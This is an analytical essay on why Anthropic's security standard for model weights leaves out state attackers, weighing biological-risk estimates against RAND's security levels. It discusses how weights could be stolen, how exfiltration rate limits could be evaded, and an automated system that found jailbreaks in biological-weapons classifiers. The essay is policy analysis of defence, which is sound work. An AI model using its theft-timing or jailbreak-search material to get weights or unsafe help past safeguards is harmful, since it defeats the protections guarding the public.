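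The change also cannot explain why Anthropic left out states, because Anthropic had excluded targeted state operations seven months earlier. But the two exclusions are related, because a state can recruit an engineer who already has access to the weights. If a company cannot stop that engineer acting alone, it cannot stop them with an intelligence service's help. So if Anthropic excluded these insiders because it could not yet stop them, it could not have promised to stop targeted state operations either, regardless of how much a state would gain from the model.

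## Whether biological risk assessment supports leaving states out

The risk explanation holds only if a state would gain little from a stolen model and the weights would not then reach people who would gain a lot. The first condition is partly a question about biology, and Anthropic has published a fair amount of evidence on it since 2025. It has tested how much its models help expert teams and has become less sure that the help is small. It has published very little about where stolen weights might end up.

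### Why a state might gain little

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the basic argument in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He hypothesised that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make and use them. A state weapons programme already has such advisers, along with laboratories, money and years to work, so the model adds little.

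Karnofsky's sample commitment follows from this. If a model could advise a novice well enough, its developer would have to make it highly unlikely that a terrorist could obtain the weights. The example doesn't mention states, and Karnofsky meant it to be free of the commercial and legal aims that shape company policies. This gives the risk explanation some support, because reasoning from the weapons threat alone led to a standard much like Anthropic's. The support isn't independent, since Karnofsky had helped develop the ideas behind these policies. A terrorist can also "obtain" weights from someone else who stole them, so the example, taken literally, would require a developer to stop a state as well if that state might let others get the weights.

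Anthropic was still using the same reasoning in its August 2026 risk report. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company presumed that AI would not much change what a well-resourced group could do with known weapons, because such a group could already make them. The blogger mostly rejected this, arguing that making a job much easier matters even for people who could already do it, and that the presumption is nearly true by definition because "well-resourced" comes close to meaning "already able".

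The problem with the definition is the more serious one here, because a state with excellent hackers may not be well-resourced in biology. For a state that does have weapons scientists, the argument is reasonable for known weapons. Such a state also has a reason not to use a pathogen that spreads, because it could reach the state's own population.

### If stolen weights spread

Greenblatt's concern that stolen weights could spread does not depend on what a state would do with pathogens. As models become more valuable, others may steal them for reasons unrelated to pathogens, and the weights could then spread widely. The danger would also grow after the theft, as people found better ways to draw out the model's capabilities.

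A state might hand the weights to an armed group it supports, lose them to another hacker, or publish them to hurt a foreign competitor. A simple comparison shows how much this matters. It uses five quantities:

- p_n is the chance that non-state attackers steal the weights.
- p_s is the chance that a state steals them.
- q is the chance that weights stolen by a state reach dangerous non-state users.
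- h_n is the harm if such users have the weights.
- h_s is the added harm that the state itself would do.

The expected harm is p_n × h_n for theft by non-state attackers and p_s × (h_s + q × h_n) for theft by states.

Suppose, using invented values, that p_n is 2 percent, p_s is 40 percent, q is 5 percent, and h_s is zero because the model is useless to the state's own weapons programme. The non-state route then comes to 0.02 × h_n, and the state route comes to 0.40 × 0.05 × h_n, which is also 0.02 × h_n. The two routes are equally dangerous, so a finding that states gain nothing would not by itself justify leaving them out.

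When h_s is zero, the routes are equal if q equals p_n divided by p_s. The table keeps p_n at 2 percent and varies q and p_s.

| Chance that a state's copy spreads (q) | Danger from states if p_s is 40% | Danger from states if p_s is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | One tenth of the non-state danger | One fortieth |
| 5% | Equal | One quarter |
| 20% | Four times | Equal |

The risk explanation therefore works if states rarely steal weights, or if they guard stolen weights extremely well. If the probability of state theft, p_s, is 40 percent, states would have to keep stolen weights from dangerous users 199 times out of 200 to reduce the danger from state theft to a tenth of the danger from non-state theft.

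The comparison favors the risk explanation by treating every non-state thief as a dangerous user. Most of the non-state attackers on Anthropic's list, such as corporate spies and criminal hackers, would probably steal a model for money, so their copies would have to reach somebody who wanted a weapon before they added to the biological risk.

Better security against criminals also increases the share of the remaining risk that comes from states, which the standard leaves out. Suppose p_n was 20 percent before the company tightened its defences and 2 percent afterwards, while p_s stayed at 40 percent and q at 5 percent. The danger from states would have been a tenth of the non-state danger before the change and equal to it afterwards.

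A company still doesn't have to defend against states. It should put its effort where it prevents the most harm, and stopping a criminal gang may cost far less than stopping an intelligence service. But then the company is leaving states out because of cost or feasibility, which supports the explanation based on what developers could achieve.

### Anthropic's treatment of the spread of stolen weights

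Anthropic did consider that stolen weights might spread. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists several ways a would-be weapon maker could get lasting help from a model. The weapon maker might steal the weights, or someone else might steal them and make a version without safeguards widely available. Anthropic judged the second case unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to release the model without the company noticing and shutting it down.

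Neither reason is convincing if the thief is a state. Anthropic's claim about difficulty covered "the vast majority of attackers", and the security standard behind it was not designed to stop targeted state operations. It is also unclear how the company would shut down copies running on computers in another country. If a state gave the weights privately to one group, that would fit neither case on the list, because the group would not have stolen the weights and nobody would have released them widely.

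Anthropic gave no probability for either kind of theft. It wrote that nobody could quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons in a way grounded in real-world statistics. Yet in the same report it estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It had some evidence for that estimate, because hundreds of people had tried to break earlier versions of the classifiers. It had no similar test for theft by states, but a rough range would still have shown how much the exclusion depended on q being small.

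Estimates of the harm are just as scarce. Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that the models of the time would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards. If h_n is 50,000, each route in the first example would account for about 1,000 expected deaths a year. The guess seems to cover every company's models, so it is probably much too high for one stolen model.

### What open-weight models change

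Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. If an open-weight model is as capable as the stolen one, a terrorist doesn't need the stolen copy, so h_n is close to zero and theft of any kind matters much less.

This is a good argument against spending heavily on security for a model that others have already matched, but it doesn't support stopping criminals while leaving states out. In the comparison above, h_n appears on both sides, so when h_s is zero, a smaller h_n shrinks both routes by the same proportion.

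Timing further supports the biological risk explanation. A theft adds danger only until open-weight models catch up, so the added danger depends on the chance that the stolen weights spread before then. If open-weight models take a year to catch up, a state that keeps its copy secret for that year removes most of the danger. But they may take longer to catch up in dangerous biology than in ordinary tasks if their developers take care to leave that knowledge out.

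In 2025 Anthropic measured the harm against the tools available in 2023, so other companies' later releases did not lower its estimate. One reason for this approach, according to Greenblatt, was that the policy was supposed to describe what would keep risk acceptable if every developer followed something similar, so one developer's carelessness should not excuse another's.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguished the "marginal" risk its models add to the risk from other developers from the "absolute" risk there would be if the whole industry had models and practices like its own. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" on both measures. By August it had raised that February rating to "low", according to thezvi.

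### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic stated in one sentence of its activation report that the promised further testing had shown Claude Opus 4 did not need the ASL-4 Standard. It did not give any CBRN-4 test scores there or say how confident it was.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave figures for the lower threshold from a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also used a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

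| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level of concern for ASL-3. The result for Opus 4 was below that, but its margin of error runs from about 2.0 to 3.0 times, which helps explain why the company could not rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3. Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical mistakes.

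This trial helps to estimate h_n, the harm that dangerous non-state users could do. It is of little use for estimating h_s, because a plan written in two days is a poor substitute for the work of a state programme with its own scientists. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released under ASL-3 anyway. It now runs such trials only for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 safeguards.

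### The laboratory trial

A good plan may still fail in the laboratory because the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a procedure rather than reading about it. Anthropic reported that experts disagree about how large an obstacle this is. If it is large, even excellent advice from a model may help beginners very little.

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment described how researchers could test this safely. They would ask people without deep expertise to use a harmless organism in laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon. Only some participants would have an AI model. Karnofsky warned that such trials would be expensive and slow.

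Anthropic supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people handle real biological materials. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because stronger models are available by the time such long studies end. That statement didn't include the number of participants, the tasks or the success rates, so "ambiguous" could mean a small effect, an uncertain one, or a clear effect from a model that was already out of date.

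In August, as thezvi reported, Anthropic cited a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. The blogger was not very worried by this figure, since AI speeds up nearly all intellectual work. He was more concerned about models that let people do things they otherwise could not do. The uplift is well below the 2.53 times found in the planning trial, though the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

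Even a clear result from a trial with beginners would not show whether security standards should leave out states. If beginners gained little, weapons risk would be a weaker reason for ASL-3 security against any kind of thief. If they gained a lot, the spread of stolen weights would be more dangerous, including weights that a state had stolen. To learn what a state would gain, researchers have to test people who already know the subject.

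### Claude Mythos 5 and expert teams

Anthropic did this in more detail for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. By then, two new thresholds had replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4: CB-1, for beginners and known weapons, and CB-2, for new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Any such team would count, whether or not it worked for a state. thezvi worried that this wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and not other ways a model could help.

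Anthropic concluded in Mythos 5's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, that the model had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Four of the tests are the most informative about trained users.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crop protection exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease | Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one |
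| Biological attack scenario | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| New chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists used the model and three had only the internet | Moderate uplift overall |
| RNA sequence task | Eight attempts by the model, compared with 57 skilled people | Better than 90 percent of the people at predicting how sequences behave |

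Anthropic considered the crop exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. Two of the specialists were world-leading experts in the disease or in resistance to it, and access to the model seemed to cancel their advantage. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams is a small sample, and if all six had been equally good, the teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. But even equal performance would be worrying, because the teams with specialists should have been well ahead. A greater weakness is that every team used the model, so the exercise compares generalists with specialists and does not measure how much the model helped either group, apart from the graders' guess about time.

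Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping the model below CB-2. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it tended to make designs too complicated. It also showed poor strategic judgment, carrying out users' plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work.

These weaknesses are more reassuring about amateurs than about states, because a state programme can supply its own strategy and its scientists can discard the bad ideas. Anthropic found that users needed scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of work to get the best out of Mythos 5. In the chemistry tests, more knowledgeable users benefited more from the model. The company expected it to provide large productivity gains "even (or perhaps especially) to experts in biology".

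For new weapons, the Mythos 5 results undermine the uplift argument's assumption that people who already know a lot have little to gain. Anthropic wrote that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". The assumption may be true of known weapons, where a competent programme needs no adviser.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 prediction that testing would show no meaningful gain for states. In the worked example, h_s can no longer be zero. If h_s were even 5 percent of h_n and the other values stayed the same, the danger from theft by states would be twice that from theft by non-state attackers.

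Anthropic responded by adding classifiers that block advanced biology in the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, and setting up a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. The classifiers would not restrict someone who had stolen the weights. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 controls against theft and said that further protections were under active development.

If biological risk determined which attackers were in scope, the finding that Mythos 5 would probably help expert teams should have brought states in, but Anthropic still did not promise to stop state attackers. This is good evidence that whether states were covered in 2026 depended on what the company could achieve. It is weaker evidence about 2025, when Anthropic's models were less capable and a different policy was in force.

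Anthropic could also still argue from risk in 2026, because it rated the danger from new weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. But it no longer relied on states having little to gain, as it had in its 2025 policy, and relied more on a catastrophe being unlikely even if they did gain.

The doubt remained in later assessments. In July 2026 Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged Claude Mythos 5.1 the same way, but said it held this view "with some uncertainty". In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the system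 card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Estimates of the risk from theft by a state

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said only that its security claims did not cover state-backed attackers. It was more direct in June, when it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

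This is an unquantified judgment about only part of p_s. The chance of theft, p_s, is the chance that a state makes a determined attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose "significant" means a 50 percent chance of success, and the chance of an attempt is 10 percent. Then p_s is 5 percent, and with p_n at 2 percent and h_s at zero, a state's copy would have to spread 40 percent of the time for the two routes to be equally dangerous. A lack of interest among states would therefore be a strong reason to worry less about them.

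Anthropic said it did not believe that states were prioritising attempts to reach the model's biological abilities, or that the risk of access was higher than for other models on the market. But Greenblatt's objection was about theft for any reason. A state that stole the model for its economy or its army would also get the biological abilities, because they are in the same weights.

The August 2026 risk report came closer to a calculation. As thezvi described it, Anthropic used three ranges for new biological weapons:

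- a chance of 1 to 10 percent that each threat actor makes a serious attempt to develop one
- a chance of 1 to 10 percent that an attempt succeeds
- a chance of 5 to 20 percent per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident.

Multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for one actor, and multiplying the low ones gives 1 in 200,000. The blogger's totals range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000, which is what ten such actors would produce. The blogger thought several of the figures were too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and pointed out that an attempt's chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

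These figures describe the chance that a weapons programme ends in disaster, whatever tools it uses, so they do not estimate the risk from theft. To work out how much a stolen Claude model would add to that chance, Anthropic would need to estimate how likely a state is to steal the model and how much the model would raise the programme's chance of success. The figures also leave out q, because they cover the actor that develops the weapon and not anyone that actor might give a stolen model to.

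Without numbers for p_s and q, nobody outside the company can rank theft by states against other ways of getting unrestricted help. One of those ways was open from May 2025 to April 2026, when the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not screen out even CB-1 threat actors. A secret copy of the weights held by one government would probably reach far fewer people, at least at first. But Anthropic could not undo the theft as it could its own mistake, because it could not recall the weights.

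Anthropic may have private estimates of these chances. It keeps the details of its threat models internal and removes sensitive passages from its published risk reports. Publishing a broad range for how often a state's copy would spread should reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders check whether the biological argument can support leaving states out.

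## What security engineers say could be built

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard left out both the largest state operations and smaller ones. In 2024, RAND judged that no AI company could defend against the largest, but it did not say that about the smaller ones. RAND's judgment is therefore a good reason to leave out the largest operations, whatever states might do with the weights, but it doesn't justify leaving out the smaller ones.

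### How RAND built its five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defines SL1 to SL5, relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at companies developing frontier AI, and eight of those worked in information security. Six did national security work for governments, and six came from the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts with experience at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

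People who would have to work under strict security rules helped judge which rules were realistic. RAND thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic among its experts, and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, for help with editing, review and strategy. Their involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, since few outsiders know how an AI company works day to day, but it means the findings are not a fully independent opinion on what Anthropic could have done.

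The team listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights and looked for real attacks that had used them. It sorted attackers into five classes by their staff, time and money. Experts then estimated how likely each method was to succeed in a single operation by each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. The team used these estimates and further rounds of advice to draw up the protections a company would need against each class.

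| Attacker | Staff | Time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicates, industrial spies | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard state operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budget of a standard state operation is much closer to a crime syndicate's than to that of a top-priority operation. But states also have advantages that a syndicate cannot easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

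The experts' estimates are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and they disagreed more about states than about criminals. Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges states by publicly known attacks will underestimate them.

### What SL4 and SL5 add to SL3

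Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Central storage, and software that makes copying harder | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for models in public use |
| Staff | Fewer people with access, second-person approval, an insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests, and a security team that knows how intelligence agencies work | Supervision of everyone who enters |
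| Suppliers | Security to match the company's own | Audits of the source code in devices | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

At SL3, the company mainly shrinks the attack surface, the parts of a system that an intruder can reach. At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and builds the protection into special hardware. It also uses confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip during processing. The number of layers of defense doubles because a state with a large stock of zero-days can break through several.

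RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to get there. Anthropic has since quoted the first judgment. RAND had left out any measure that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so the obstacle was engineering rather than science. One missing piece was a device that would answer queries to a model while keeping the weights locked inside. Banks and others already use similar devices for encryption keys. RAND thought that developing and installing the critical measures might take about five years.

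### Why SL5 does not settle the question of SL4

RAND did not call SL4 impossible, but it said that confidential computing, one of the main SL4 measures, was not yet ready for production in mid-2024, although experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was feasible in the near term. Most of the other SL4 measures look feasible, though expensive and unpleasant to work under. In its discussion of SL5, RAND also warned that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against "a determined and capable state actor", which might include some SL4 attackers.

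Anthropic's exclusion covers every state programme that specifically targets the company. That includes both the billion-dollar operation that RAND thought nobody could stop and the ten-million-dollar operation that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year. If Anthropic's only reason had been that SL5 was impossible, it could have excluded just the top-priority operations and promised to stop the rest.

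Anthropic would have had some reasons not to make that promise. A company can't tell how highly a foreign government ranks it as a target, and a leading AI developer is probably near the top of several governments' lists. SL4 might then protect it mainly from the states least interested in attacking it. These are reasons to doubt that SL4 would be worth the effort, but Anthropic might still have been able to reach it.

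RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued only about details at SL3, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, in which case Anthropic could have included states in its standard with little extra effort. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case Anthropic could never honestly include the most capable states.

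The experts also disagreed about the drawbacks of security measures, most strongly when the measures would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Company staff can best judge these drawbacks but would be affected by them, while government specialists would not be affected and know the attackers better. RAND did not report which group held which view, so it is hard to tell how much of the dispute was about facts.

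### What ASL-3 required in practice

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, many of which other careful companies already used. Besides second-person approval and the block on unapproved software, it required extra reviews of changes to the code that protects the weights, and a cryptographic signature to show who made each change. Cloud companies that host Claude must have equivalent controls.

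In 2025 Anthropic increased security roughly to the point where it begins to slow the work down. About one in nineteen employees worked in security and related jobs. To keep its engineers working at full speed, the company used Claude to help review routine code changes, and it wrote that its new review rules added protection "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". RAND expected a company at SL4 to make significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than at any lower level.

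*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at about SL3 overall, but notes that Anthropic's approved-software rule is an SL4 measure and that its limits on outgoing data come close to one. A company can therefore bring individual controls up to SL4 gradually. But a few strong controls do not make a system SL4, because attackers can use another route. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere.

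### How a data limit slows a theft

Anthropic considered the limit on outgoing data the most experimental of its main controls. The limit relies on the size of model weights, which makes them awkward to steal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 security experts, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, as an employee could with a research idea. Weights are also harder to move over a network unnoticed.

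The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the speed at which data can leave. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes.

| Speed of outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

An intruder copying the whole model at 10 megabytes a second would finish in just over a day, but at 100 kilobytes a second would have to go unnoticed for almost four months.

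The limit therefore has to match how quickly the company notices intruders. For a one-terabyte model, it has to be below about 390 kilobytes a second if the company takes 30 days to find an intruder, and below about 32 if it takes a year. Skilled state hackers often go undetected for years, according to RAND, so a limit strict enough for criminals may be too loose for them.

A strict limit also interferes with legitimate work. A popular AI service sends out far more than 100 kilobytes, or about 17,000 words of plain text, every second. The company could spread the traffic over many exits, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled ten exits at 100 kilobytes a second could take the model in 12 days instead of 116. RAND's experts had a heated debate about this control. Some called it incredibly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful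 to normal use.

In May 2025 Anthropic had only "preliminary" limits, which it expected to become strict enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights undetected. It did not publish the speeds they allowed.

The 116-day figure holds only if all outgoing data passes through the limit, so early, partial limits give much less assurance. A single exempt connection at 10 megabytes a second cuts the time to 28 hours. Anthropic said it still had exceptions to its controls to remove, but did not say which controls they affected. A second, less protected copy of the weights would have the same effect as an exempt connection. Assurance also depends on what enforces the limit. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limits on the network, whereas RAND's SL4 requires hardware, which an intruder who has taken over the network cannot simply reconfigure.

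Anthropic wrote that even the early version had forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made intruders easier to detect. It also called the limits a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world, and said this might eventually be necessary.

### Impossible, too late or too slow

Whether Anthropic could have stopped states depends on what "could" means, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 differs for each meaning.

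RAND judged that SL5 was not possible with the equipment of 2024, and engineers have been working on the problem since. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The group has since grown to more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published the first version of their SL5 standard.

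Thiergart was also scheduled to present a set of SL5 controls at a July 2026 workshop on AI data centres at NIST (2026), the US standards agency. A RAND researcher was due to present a standard for SL3 in the same session. That month, the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compared AI data centres with older supercomputers to find threats and gaps in security. Two years after RAND's report, experts were still working out the written standards for SL3 as well as SL5.

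None of this shows that anyone has reached SL5. Even a company that did would have no guarantee of security, because RAND defines SL5 as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations. But by 2026 there was so much detailed work on the controls that "not built yet" describes the problem better than "impossible".

The strongest version of the achievability explanation is that SL5 could not have been built in time. Five years from RAND's report is 2029, and three years from Thiergart's talk is 2028. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, in the same month as that talk. On either estimate, it could not have had SL5 ready by then, however much it spent.

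The same problem appears in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The company considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027, completing "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list.

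Anthropic has some control over that timetable, though, because it decides when to train and release its models and could wait until the defence was ready. Competitors might not wait, which is a serious consideration, but "not in time" then means that Anthropic could not wait without falling behind. RAND did not estimate how long SL4 would take, but it thought a company that gave priority to its urgent recommendations could carry out most of them within about a year. These included giving fewer people access, improving insider threat programmes and starting work on confidential computing, which RAND thought would be harder than the others.

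**"Possible, but it slows research"** probably fits SL4 best. Under RAND's benchmark for that level, the company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals and gives the security team the power to refuse compromises. Researchers would wait for approvals, use fewer outside tools and see fewer of their colleagues' results. This would also slow some safety research, because people who look for dangerous behaviour in a new model need access to it.

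Anthropic has begun to measure what such security would require. According to its *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, the company started in February 2026 with a list of ambitious security projects it might try. One was to build a small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection. Another was to study whether it could use confidential computing at every stage of a model's development. A third was to test a system in which even its own researchers could use the models only through a controlled interface, without access to the raw weights.

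The company chose the imitation research environment and a way of signing a model's outputs to prove which weights produced them. The signatures help more against sabotage than theft. In May, the company postponed the deadline for the first phase of the research environment from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on general hardening first. RAND's advice to finish one security level before investing in the next partly supports that choice. But RAND also advises companies that need several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures early, and isolated networks are surely among those.

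By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and run its own kinds of work in them. Most of the effort had gone into finding out how much the isolation would reduce productivity, and the company had put off physical protection for other work. It had listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them in its real systems. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

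That is quick progress for a company that doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within two years. But the two statements may be about different things, since running a finished model mostly requires text to go in and out, while researchers need to open the model up, change it and compare versions. A company might therefore be able to run models in isolation years before it could do research that way.

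Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it measured. A 50 percent loss would explain why states were still out of scope much better than a 5 percent loss would. Even so, a company measures how much a defence would slow it down only if it thinks it could build the defence. By late 2026 Anthropic seems to have been asking how much protection against states would slow it down, at least for part of its work, rather than whether such protection was possible. This is weaker evidence about what Anthropic thought in October 2024, when it first published its list of excluded attackers and had less experience with these measures.

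### When AI finds the flaws

The ASL-3 list separates attackers partly by whether they can build new attack methods, which made sense when only a few organisations could do so. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited set of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may now rival some of the most sophisticated and best-funded hackers. The essay reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

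In 2024, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation by the most capable attackers in each class would succeed against a company with basic security.

| Method | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Having many zero-days at once | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
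| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Even before Mythos Preview, the best criminal groups could often find a zero-day, but states had many more. RAND wrote that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days "looks very different" from defending against one with two, because many layers of defence and monitoring software fail against the larger number. If a gang can use an AI model to find dozens of flaws, it gains one of the main advantages that states had in software. It still lacks a state's ability to place agents in a company or tap the company's communications, so the gap between gangs and states has narrowed more in hacking than in spying.

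Anthropic built an AI system to search for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the people who had entered its bug bounties. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Getting past a classifier is different from breaking into a network, but both depend on trying many approaches until one works.

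Defenders can use the same models. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to be able to find zero-days itself. In 2024 that meant hiring rare specialists, but it may now mean paying for computing time. AI could therefore make protection against states cheaper as well as more necessary. Defenders benefit less when they have to wait for a supplier to fix a flaw, especially if an attacker can act within 10 hours.

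Intruders do not always need such skill. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched the limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly used the model through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts this among several recent security lapses at the company. As far as the essay reports, the group did not take the model's weights. But the incident shows that a company can fail to stop attackers well within the scope of its security standard, which is a practical reason to fix ordinary weaknesses before preparing for intelligence agencies.

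We can test the two explanations by imagining a criminal gang with a state's hacking ability. Read literally, the ASL-3 list keeps such a gang in scope, because it has neither state-level resources nor a state's backing. Anthropic would then have to stop attacks of a kind it had declined to promise to stop when they came from a state. The risk explanation supports keeping the gang in scope, since criminals might sell the weights to the sort of beginners the standard is about. If the standard instead depends on what Anthropic can achieve, we would expect the company to weaken its promise.

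So far Anthropic has kept the promise about its controls but become more cautious about how well they will work. In a part of the roadmap dated February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, it said that its protections would stay at least as rigorous as they were, and that it hoped and expected they would still be enough against most attackers. But it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. A company can keep its protections just as rigorous while more groups become able to steal its weights.

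## What a policy author and the 2026 rewrite say about how the line was set

Holden Karnofsky helped devise the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, and later led the rewrite that replaced it. On the day the rewrite came out, 24 February 2026, he published a personal account of what had gone wrong with the old version. He wrote that its goals had come from ideas about risk rather than from what a company could do, and that some of its security goals could not be met in the time available.

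### Where the old goals came from

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on the basic idea of a responsible scaling policy. He hoped that a public target would push a company to prepare its safeguards, and that governments could later turn common practices into law. He did not expect such policies to lead to a long voluntary pause. METR's original proposal even suggested an escape clause that would let a company carry on if less careful competitors were racing ahead, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

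By 2026 Karnofsky thought the most useful goals were ambitious but achievable. He judged Anthropic's old ones by that test.

| Goal | Karnofsky's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making models hard to jailbreak for weapons work | Ambitious and, as it turned out, achievable |
| ASL-3 security, leaving out sophisticated insiders | Achievable but not very ambitious |
| ASL-3 security, including sophisticated insiders | Ambitious but not reasonably achievable |
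| The safeguards expected at CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, including protection against state programmes | Not close to achievable |

He explained this uneven record by saying that the goals came from "abstract views of what risk mitigations would make risk low". This directly supports the risk explanation, because if the policies had been designed to require only what companies could do, they would not have required protection against states at any level.

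But Karnofsky also explained why he had gone along with goals that might be impossible. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would push back on goals they couldn't meet. Some goals that looked impossible might turn out to be feasible, though he already believed that protecting weights from states might not be if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable, starting work on it, and figuring something out later.

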